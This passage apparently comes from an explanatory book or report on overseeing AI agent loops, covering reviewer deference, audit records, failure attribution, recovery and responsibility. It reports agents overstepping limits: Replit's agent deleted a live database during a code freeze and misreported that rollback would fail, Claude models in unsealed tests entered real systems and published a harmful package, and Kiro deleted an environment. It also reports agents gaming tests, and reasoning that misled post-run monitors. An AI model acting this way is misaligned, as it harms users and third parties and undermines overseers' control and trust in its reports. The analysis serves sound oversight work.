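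The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. They did worse overall, but their accuracy still tended to depend on whether the assistant was right. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback. When they asked the assistant for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Money and feedback together doubled the rejection rate, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

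Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. On the figures from the first experiment, access to the assistant improves a person's results on average as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time, assuming that people don't change their behaviour as its accuracy changes. But a reviewer is there to catch the agent's mistakes, and people did worse with the assistant than without it when it was wrong.

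The experiments make it plausible that reviewers defer too much, but the rates they measured don't apply to code review. Participants solved brain-teasers with one correct answer, and most had no professional stake in the result. A developer can run the code and read the tests, and her name is on the approval. But a wrong change to a large program is much harder to recognise than a wrong answer to a short problem.

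### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine such findings into a stronger claim: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Bainbridge's irony of automation is that people lose skill and awareness as they practice less. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to critical thinking, which they argue also weakens with long use of AI.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, and a tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. Training could therefore reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

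They recommend combining many remedies, most of them from research on automation and human–computer interaction. The table shows how some apply to the nightly loop.

| Remedy | In the nightly loop | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | The reviewer reads the failed test and notes the likely cause before opening the draft | Each review takes longer |
| Prompts to reflect | Before approving a risky change, she writes down what assumption the approval depends on | She may start to fill it in without thinking |
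| Planted errors | The team mixes in a few drafts with known faults and counts how many she catches | Managers could use the results to rate staff |
| Unaided practice | Each reviewer regularly repairs some failed tests by hand | She has less time for reviews |
| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers switch to other work before their attention fades | Others have to take over |
| Separate incentives | Nobody's performance rating depends on how many changes the team merges | The team may merge less |

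The last remedy would have been relevant at the company that doubled its output, where the official measure of success rose with every approval. The experiments by Shaw and Nave give some support for planting errors, provided the reviewer learns immediately what she missed. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the remedies together on people who oversee agents.

The paper also responds to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. The paper agrees that these would help, but points out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that the explanation can be wrong.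 The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that current safety rules depend on oversight, and that approval is a poor guide for training when the people giving it are not paying attention.

The evidence is not enough to establish the claim as a general law. The trials show that people can learn less when they hand over a task, but also that AI can help them learn more. No experiment described here tracked people over months to measure whether they became worse at overseeing agents. Even the company data are ambiguous. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the rise in volume, and only the silent approvals doubled. Reviewers therefore got as much practice at commenting as before, although most were probably writing less code themselves.

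There is good evidence that people who accept finished work without trying to understand it learn little from it and miss many of its errors. That is reason enough to try the easier remedies, such as noting the likely cause of a failure before reading the agent's draft.

Most of the remedies take up reviewing time, which is already scarce. If the team spends a fifth of that time on unaided repairs, its capacity falls from 20 reviews a day to 16. For a loop that proposes 15 changes a day, the average wait per change would then rise from a fifth of a day to a full day. To restore the old delay, the designer would have to limit the loop to 11 changes a day.

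## Finding the cause of a failure and correcting the loop

Some faults pass both the automatic checks and the morning review. Suppose that on Monday night an agent in the nightly repair loop fixes a failed test for discounts, and a team member merges the change. On Thursday, customers report that the shop is applying the discount twice. The team needs a post-hoc audit of Monday's run to find out which change caused this, why the agent made it, and how to stop the loop from doing it again.

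### What to keep on record

An audit can use only what the loop saved at the time. For Monday's repair, the team would need six kinds of record.

| Record | In Monday's repair | What the team can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The failed test, the project's rules and the notes the agent read | Whether the agent started from false information |
| Versions | Identifiers for the code, the instructions, the model and the harness | Which set-up produced the fault |
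| Tool calls | Each command with its result, in order | What the agent did |
| Approvals | The second agent's verdict and the team member's approval, each for an exact version | Who accepted the change, and whether it altered afterwards |
| Results | The test results and the merged change | What the checks covered |
| Reason for stopping | "Success", with the evidence for it | Whether the loop finished or gave up |

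The inputs alone aren't enough, because a rerun may not go the same way. The harness should write the records, not the agent.

MewDesign's loops keep their records on GitHub, where people can read them, rather than relying on what one agent tells another. But the loops could still update some status records later. For an audit, each new status should be a separate entry so that reviewers can see what the record contained when a person relied on it. Pang and colleagues suggest testing whether an independent reviewer can explain every consequential step from the records alone, but they leave that test to future work.

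A company that uses someone else's agent may not hold the agent's logs. Passi and Singh therefore advise such companies to secure access to the logs, and to set a rule for how long the builder must keep them, before adopting a product.

### Ninety messages about one question

Complete records can still be hard to use. In the Magentic-One test that Passi and Singh cite, five agents answered a trivia question about which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. One agent planned the work and directed the other four, which wrote code, ran it, handled files and browsed the web. The log of their 90 messages is about as long as a research paper.

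Reading the log's 7,230 words once takes half an hour at 240 words a minute. If each of the nightly loop's 20 repairs left a log of the same length, reading them all would take ten hours. Even after reading a log, a person often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint, or why other agents accepted its answer. The relevant information may also be spread across several places, such as the plan, the tool calls and the agent's memory.

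Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. The team could then start from the line of code that subtracts the second discount, find the command that wrote it, and look at what the agent had read just before. This is much faster than reading from the beginning, but it works only when somebody already knows that the result is wrong.

### A correct result from the wrong method

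In the fruit-fly case, an agent used one fly to represent the whole group and got acceptable figures by luck, so nothing in the result showed the error. The laboratory had filmed the flies while an LED turned on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The laboratory normally averages the speeds for each fly first, then averages across the group.

The agent delivered a tidy file with three figures: speed with the light on, speed with it off, and the difference. The scientists at first thought it had succeeded, but when they reviewed the run, they found that it had picked a fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's data for all the others. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

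Suppose, for example, that the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 millimetres per second. The average is 4, so an agent that uses only the fourth fly gets the right answer, and a person who checks only that answer won't find the mistake. If the agent uses only the fifth fly in the next experiment and the flies respond the same way, its answer will be 10, which is two and a half times the correct average.

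The shortcut of copying one fly's data also hides how much the flies differ. If one fly sped up by 20 and the other four did not react, the average would still be 4, but a biologist would draw a very different conclusion than if all five had sped up by 4.

Once the scientists know about the shortcut, they can check for it automatically. They could require a table with one average per fly and have a program confirm that it includes every fly and has no duplicate rows. They could also run the agent's method on a second dataset in which the flies differ widely. Neither check would have been obvious before somebody read the record of the run.

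### Locating the agent and the step

Several research groups are trying to automate the search for causes. A common starting point is a classification of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). As Passi and Singh summarise it, the classification has three categories:

- **Specification:** an agent departs from the task's requirements or loses track of earlier instructions.
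- **Verification:** an agent checks the work but fails to find the error.
- **Misalignment between agents:** agents fail to pass on or ask for information that another agent needs.

Failures in the first two categories also occur when an agent works alone. The double discount could involve all three categories if the drafting agent ignored a pricing rule, the second agent missed the mistake, and neither told the other which files it had read. Knowing the category narrows down the kind of remedy, but the team still has to find the step where the run went wrong.

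Researchers call this task failure attribution. They give a program the log of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two measures. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the program picks the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent. High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve. If five agents had each sent 18 of the 90 messages in the trivia log, a random guess would name the right agent 20% of the time but the right message only about 1% of the time. Even when the program names the right agent, a person may still have to read 18 messages to find the one that caused the failure.

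These tests use logs from runs that people have already labelled. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a set of 184 failed runs by two agent systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, both using GPT-4o. It also describes AgenTracer, a small model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures to find the decisive step. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so methods that work on its mistakes may not work on those of current agents.

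Most methods ask a language model to read the log and reason about it. According to *DCFA* (2026), these methods often give shallow answers and do worse on long logs, where people most need help. *DCFA* instead maps which steps depend on which others and examines the chains between them, much as a person would work back from a faulty line of code. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) gives each step an error score without generating text. On the 2025 benchmark Who&When, it located the faulty step more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Teams would still have to test such a tool on failures whose causes they know, because outperforming other methods on a benchmark does not show how often the tool is right about their own logs.

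Scores from different benchmarks can also be hard to compare, because researchers define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose the discount agent accepts a false note at step 4, overlooks a contradictory comment in the code at step 15 and submits its draft at step 40. *DCFA* defines the cause as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, which is step 4. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. By that definition the cause is step 40, because the agent could have corrected itself at any time before it submitted.

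Both answers are useful, because step 4 shows where to prevent the mistake and step 40 shows the last point where a check could have caught it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several steps in one run may qualify as decisive but still looks for a single one, while *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents and steps. A list of contributing steps is probably more helpful for correcting a loop than a single step.

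All these methods start with one run that is known to have failed, so a team would not have used them on the fruit-fly run, which passed. They could also miss a cause in an earlier run. If an agent wrote the false discount note the previous Friday, Monday's log shows only that another agent read it. The team has to trace the note back to the run that produced it.

### Undoing, repairing and preventing

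Once the team knows the cause, it has three separate corrections to make.

| Correction | After the double discount | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the effect | Take the change out of the live product and correct the affected orders | The original test fails again, so the loop may try the same repair |
| Repair the output | Write a correct fix for the discount code | The false note is still there for the next agent to read |
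| Change the loop | Remove the note, make agents check notes against the code, and add a test for double discounts | Customers' past orders are still wrong |

Teams can easily stop after the first or second, because the product then works again. But the loop can produce the same fault the following night if its cause remains.

Undoing what an agent has done is often harder than it sounds. Replit, a platform on which people build apps by instructing an agent, keeps separate histories for an app's code and its live data. According to its documentation, restoring one leaves the other unchanged. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the data, roll back the code and publish the app again.

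A restore also replaces all the live data. If an agent corrupts some prices at 2 a.m. and the team restores the database at 10 a.m. to its state before the error, the team loses eight hours of orders. Replit lets users view the earlier data first, so the team could instead copy back only the damaged prices. This is safer than guessing which point to restore to, because a user can restore to an earlier point afterwards but not to a later one. By default, the history goes back only seven days. Restoring the database also can't recall emails the app has already sent.

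The team should save the run's records before it undoes anything. On Replit, rolling back the code also returns the agent's memory to its earlier state, which could remove information needed for an audit.

Changing the loop means changing its contract or its checks. MewDesign introduced its version-bound approvals when code changed after it had been approved. In response to interrupted runs, it made loops look for existing work before creating more. Pang and colleagues consider these accumulated rules and checks more valuable than any record of a conversation with a capable model.

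The team can test its correction by running the changed loop on the inputs from Monday's run, but one clean result is weak evidence that the correction worked. If the old loop made the mistake in 20% of runs, it would produce five clean runs in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The team needs 14 clean runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

### Resuming after an interruption

A loop can also do damage when it restarts after a crash. Suppose the computer restarts just after an agent has opened a pull request but before the loop has recorded it. The notes still list the repair as unfinished, so a loop that doesn't check for an existing pull request would repeat the work and open a second one. A duplicate pull request is only a nuisance, but the same fault in a loop that handles payments would charge a customer twice.

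Pang and colleagues assume that any request may run more than once, and treat a restart as a comparison between the records and the real state of the system. In the nightly loop, that would work as follows:

1. The loop reads the current code, test results and open pull requests, and doesn't rely on what the interrupted agent remembered.
2. It claims the repair again, so that no other run works on it.
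3. It searches for a pull request with the label for this repair. The label combines the failed test, the stage of work and the exact version of the code.
4. If the pull request exists, the loop records it and moves on. If not, the agent does the work.
5. The loop files the result under the same label, so that a later retry can recognise it.

The third step prevents the duplicate. It requires the loop to check whether the action happened, which is not always possible with an outside service.

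In an example from the conference organiser AI Engineer, a program charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. When the program restarts, it uses the saved result of the charge and retries only the receipt. But if the charge went through and the program lost the record of it, it will try to charge the customer again after restarting. The payment service then has to detect the repeated request, for instance because both requests carry the same number. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

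MewDesign has these mechanisms, but Pang and colleagues did not test whether they work or measure how often duplicates occur or how long recovery takes. A team could test its own loop by stopping it after each step, restarting it and counting the duplicates. It should do this in a test environment, since a failed test could otherwise charge real customers.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

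In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change. He was prompting the agent himself, not running it in a loop, but a loop with the same access could have deleted the database with nobody watching.

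SaaStr's first chance to detect the danger came before the work began. The agent's test version of the app used the same database as the live app, which SaaStr had never thought possible. SaaStr could have discovered this in a minute by adding an invented customer to the test version and looking for it in the live app.

The agent's behaviour during the freeze was a second warning sign. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. If any of those changes came before the deletion, they showed that the freeze was only an instruction. A gate on destructive commands would have been the last chance to prevent the loss.

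The agent then made the recovery harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

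Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separate databases matter most because they work even if the agent disobeys instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. When the user publishes the app, Replit warns about possible data loss and applies changes in the database's structure to the live version after the user approves them.

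A user can still lose data by wrongly approving such a change, and Replit's separation may not apply to an app that uses another company's database. The original cause is also only partly known. As The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't reconstruct why the agent issued the command.

### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

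Anthropic had far better records of a more serious failure, but it took months to look at them. The company regularly tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. In 2026 it discovered that some of these tests had run with internet access, although the models were told in their prompts that they had none. In seven runs, Claude models entered the systems of real organisations.

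Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environments. Either could have detected the problem at several points.

| When | What could have revealed the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Trying to reach an outside address from the test environment | Neither company knew that the connection was open |
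| At the first outside connection | An automatic alert that stops the run | Nothing stopped the run |
| After the run | A review of the transcripts or network logs | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts |

In the run that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions. At around the 1,400th, it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An alert at the first connection would have come more than 1,300 actions before publication, leaving plenty of time to intervene.

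On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic began the review and stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and the next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

That first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An audit that starts with the runs where a failure seems possible can miss runs that somebody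 wrongly believed to be safe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added others:

- Testers must verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- Software blocks an attempt to escape or an unexpected connection, ends the task and alerts a person.
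- Prompts state which systems the model may touch, and give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims that may turn out to be false.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for ways around an impossible one.

Anthropic asks the same of outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The changes address the route these incidents took. Whether they are enough depends on why the models continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. Anthropic at first relied on the models' own explanations for this.

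### Whether an agent can explain its own failure

Asking the agent is the quickest way to get an explanation of a failure, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect, and consider them a poor substitute for an audit. Replit's agent, for example, said that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results, and SaaStr and several news reports repeated this. The word is only text that the agent produced when Lemkin questioned it, and the same agent was wrong about the rollback.

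Anthropic's investigation shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead even experts. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, basing this on the models' repeated statements in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew that claim and accepted that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said.

The new analysis compared Mythos 5's reasoning with the evidence it had seen. Anthropic showed each tool result separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

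Anthropic could not settle the matter by questioning the model afterwards, because the model's answers depended on how the question was asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told its answer was a private note. When Anthropic asked why it was carrying on after admitting some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases.

Rerunning part of the log with one change was more informative. When Anthropic added evidence at one point in the run that the internet connection was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before, so a belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet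 stopped it from using its original route.

Such reruns can also test a correction. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. This is another reason for loop designers to enforce boundaries in software.

These experiments also have weaknesses. Anthropic was investigating its own product, language models graded most of the answers, and a rerun that starts in the middle of a log may continue bad behaviour that was already there. Because researchers have more experience interpreting the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, Anthropic still trusts these more than the newer methods. It has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

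An agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the discount agent reports that it relied on Friday's note, the team can check whether the log shows it opening that note, then rerun the repair without the note. If the fault doesn't recur in enough reruns, the team has good evidence, independent of the agent's report, that the note contributed to it.

An automatic monitor can be misled in the same way as a person. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably.

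The revised explanation also meant that Anthropic had to make its models less willing to disregard evidence. Sealing the test environments would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed that willingness. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, though more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

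## Who answers for a loop's errors

Once the team has traced the double discount to a false note, it may want to know who is responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four things, and a different person can be responsible in each sense.

| Sense | What it means | In the double discount |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Contributing to the error | The agent that wrote the false note, the agent that relied on it, the second agent that passed the draft, and the team member who merged it |
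| Blame | Failing to do something one could and should have done | Perhaps the loop designer, if she knew that agents trusted old notes without checking them |
| Answerability | Having to explain the error and respond to questions about it | The person who owns the checkout code |
| Liability | Having to pay for it | The company that runs the shop, unless a contract or the law passes the cost on |

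Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, uses an invented case to separate cause from responsibility. A model writes a division by zero into a program, a developer approves the change without reading it closely, and the program crashes during enrolment. The model produced the fault, but to decide who is responsible, Camargo would also examine the review, the release process, the harness and the organisation that runs the service.

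A person can also be answerable for an error without being to blame for it. A head teacher may have to explain an accident on a school trip although she did nothing wrong. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a definition by the governance scholar Mark Bovens. Under it, an accountable person must explain and justify her conduct to a forum that can question and judge her, with consequences to follow. In the case of the double discount, the forum might be the company's managers.

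### Six candidates

At least six parties can contribute to a loop's error, and they differ in what they control and what they are likely to know.

| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Training, testing and what it publishes about the model | Failures seen in its own tests |
| Product builder | The harness, default permissions and displays | How users commonly get into trouble |
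| Deployer | Access, staffing, deadlines and whether to use the loop at all | The workload and past incidents |
| Loop designer | The goal, the agents' authority, the checks and the stopping rules | What the loop is for and what it could damage |
| Reviewer | How closely she examines a change | What she finds in it |
| Approver | Whether the change goes ahead | What the request and the reviewer tell him |

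One person often has several of these roles. In the nightly loop, the team member who reviews a draft also approves it. A company that runs its own agent product is both product builder and deployer.

### The engineer as owner

Many engineers hold that whoever ships the work is fully accountable for it, even if an agent wrote it. Osmani bases this view on three terms. Quality covers the checks that people install before the system runs, which produce evidence. The verdict is a person's decision based on that evidence, such as to ship the change, block it, narrow it or add a guardrail. Answerability means that the person can explain the decision if asked.

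Osmani argues that agents can choose, merge and escalate within a policy but "cannot inherit the consequences". An agent can't lose its job or its reputation, and it can't compensate a customer. This is a good reason not to hold the agent responsible, but it doesn't show that the engineer is responsible rather than the company, which can also lose money and reputation.

A better argument for a single owner is that people are more careful when they know nobody else will catch the error. If a designer, a reviewer and a manager could each have caught the double discount, each may have relied on the other two. Under a related rule in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the "downstream principle", whoever accepts an input is responsible for accepting it. Once the user has agreed to take responsibility for safe use, the provider remains responsible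 only for serious bugs.

Ownership in Osmani's sense requires the authority to block a change. If an engineer's manager won't let her do that, it would be unfair to make her answer for the change's errors.

### Sharing responsibility between builders and deployers

Passi and Singh start with users who lack that authority or can't see what the agent is doing. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that control depends on choices other people made earlier. Builders decide what users can inspect and change, and deployers decide how much time, training and authority users get. Mitchell and colleagues similarly find that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have almost none of the tools they would need for it.

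Contracts can widen this mismatch. Farrag and Saber compared the product documentation of four coding agents with 18 policy documents from seven providers. The terms for one agent, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but according to its documentation, Cursor can evaluate a change itself and record the result as an approval. A company could therefore have an approval on file even though no one had done the evaluation the terms require.

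When several parties share responsibility, each can end up with too little of it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Passi and Singh largely avoid this by giving each party a different duty. The builder has to make it possible to trace a result back to the steps behind it, and the deployer has to give reviewers enough time to do so. A reviewer who had the means and the time to check but didn't would be to blame.

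### Moral crumple zones

Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to describe users who take the blame for failures they could not prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the machine, which protects the technology's reputation.

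One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she also looks at the designers of the control room and at the managers, who had known for weeks that a pipe was clogging and kept the reactor running.

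Safety rules can make this misplaced blame almost automatic. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after its pilots suddenly had to take over from the automation. Under the certification standard that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. Even if the handover is too difficult for people, the autopilot meets the standard and any failure is attributed to the pilot. An approval gate can have the same effect: if a company regards its loop as safe because a person approves every merge, each bad merge will look like the approver's mistake.

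Elish does not think every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer and its software. The story became public after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not see the malfunction. Crumple zones are more likely right after a well-publicised accident in which an operator seems to have had a chance to act. The reviewer in the nightly loop would seem to have had that chance, because her name is on the merge.

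The crumple zone concept describes how blame may fall on the wrong person, but it doesn't identify the right one. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes holding the humans who configure the agent entirely responsible under strict liability, so they would have to pay even if no one proved they were at fault. A firm could then no longer use its agent's reasoning as an excuse. This rule is reasonable if the company pays. But if it is used to assign blame, it could move the crumple zone from the reviewer to the loop designer, who may have worked to someone else's deadline with a model whose defects she could not know.

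### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises the opposite worry, that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. Ordinarily, the operator of a machine is responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operating manual passes control to the operator by describing what the machine will do.

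No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which no developer, deployer or user completely controls.

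But responsibility doesn't normally require complete control. The designer of the nightly loop can't predict which drafts will be wrong, but if two in 20 usually are, she can choose her checks accordingly. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, which seems too strict. A driver who ignores worn brakes is careless even though he can't know which trip will end in a crash.

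The gap is also narrower for a loop that learns only through its notes. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose stored knowledge nobody can read, with programs that store facts in a form people can inspect and correct. The nightly loop uses a neural network, but the false note about discounts was in plain text, and anyone on the team could have deleted it.

Another response is to ask who should answer for an error even if nobody is to blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider people who supervise an agent mainly by setting its rules in advance and revising them after each run, as a loop designer does. They argue for "strict moral answerability", meaning that the person who set the rules must answer for the agent's actions, even if she is not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand. They acknowledge that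 this leaves a problem of moral luck. Two designers may write equally careful instructions, yet only the one whose agent happens to cause harm will have to explain herself. That is easier to accept when she owes an explanation than when she faces punishment.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). He would assign full moral responsibility to everyone who causally contributed to an outcome, whatever they intended, unless there is reason to make an exception. The paper questions whether toolmakers have the foresight and power that blame normally requires. Holding everyone fully responsible also does little to help a team decide who should change what.

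People harmed by a loop's errors can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Matthias notes that insurance and taxation already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Testing the views on four faults

Control and knowledge can help assign blame for particular faults. A party is to blame to the extent that it could have prevented the fault or made it much less likely, and knew or could reasonably have found out about the risk. Matthias requires that a person know the relevant facts, but the condition must also cover what they could reasonably have found out. Otherwise, a builder could escape blame by never testing its model.

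| Fault in the nightly loop | Who could have prevented it | Who knew or could have known | Who is mostly to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague goal leads an agent to remove a fraud check | Loop designer, reviewer | Loop designer | Loop designer |
| A weak test passes a draft that breaks payments in yen | Loop designer, deployer | Loop designer, and the deployer if someone had warned it | Loop designer, or the deployer if it refused time for better tests |
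| A hurried reviewer merges a faulty draft | Reviewer, deployer | Both | The deployer if it set an impossible workload, otherwise the reviewer |
| The model has a defect that its builder knew about and kept quiet | Model builder | Model builder | Model builder |

A designer gives her agents the vague goal "make the failed checkout tests pass". One test fails because a fraud check takes too long, so an agent removes the check. The designer is to blame because she wrote the goal and could have added a sentence protecting the fraud check. Agents are known to fill gaps in their instructions, so she can't plausibly call this unforeseeable. A reviewer who saw the deleted check and merged the draft anyway would share the blame.

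A developer wrote the weak payment test years ago, when the shop accepted only euros. The test contributed to the error, but the developer had no reason to expect that a loop would rely on it. The designer chose it as a verifier and could have checked what it covered. If she asked for a week to write better tests and her manager refused, much of the blame shifts to the deployer, who had been warned and could have acted.

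A reviewer with one hour for 20 drafts can review only four properly if each takes 15 minutes. She is to blame if she was free to leave the other 16 until the next day but merged them unread. If her manager insisted that she clear the queue within that hour, the company made careful review impossible. It could have known this was dangerous, because approval fatigue is well documented.

Suppose the model tends to write code that recognises a test's input when it can't find an honest solution. The builder saw this in its own tests and did not disclose it. No outsider could have known, and only the builder could have retrained the model. Matthias allows, in a footnote to his lift example, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without properly advertising its dangers. If the builder had published the defect, the loop's owners could have added hidden tests or chosen another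 model, and they would share the blame if they did neither. The builder would still be responsible for selling the model in that condition.

No single party is to blame in all four cases, which supports Passi and Singh. But the shop's customers can't be expected to find out which case applies before anyone will speak to them. Somebody at the company has to explain what happened and put it right every time, and Osmani's single owner works well for that. The two views conflict mainly when a company automatically blames the person who has to explain an error.

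### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows that responsibility for an error can depend on how the error is described. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system customers use to track their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

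Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described a very limited event that affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

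The Financial Times attributed a second outage to AI tools. Amazon denied that the outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

The accounts of the December event give largely compatible explanations of its causes, since an agent can choose a destructive action and excessive permissions can let it through. The accounts differ over which cause deserves attention. Calling the event "user error" treats the permissions as the engineer's responsibility and the agent as an ordinary tool. But if the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them, which would weaken the case for blaming the engineer. Amazon employed the engineer, built Kiro and ran the affected system, so it had far more control over the design than an ordinary customer would.

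The press account's emphasis on what Kiro chose to do can also mislead readers, by making the agent look like the culprit and drawing attention away from the people who gave it access. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But its statement does not address whether a person would have chosen to, and outsiders can't judge that without the logs.

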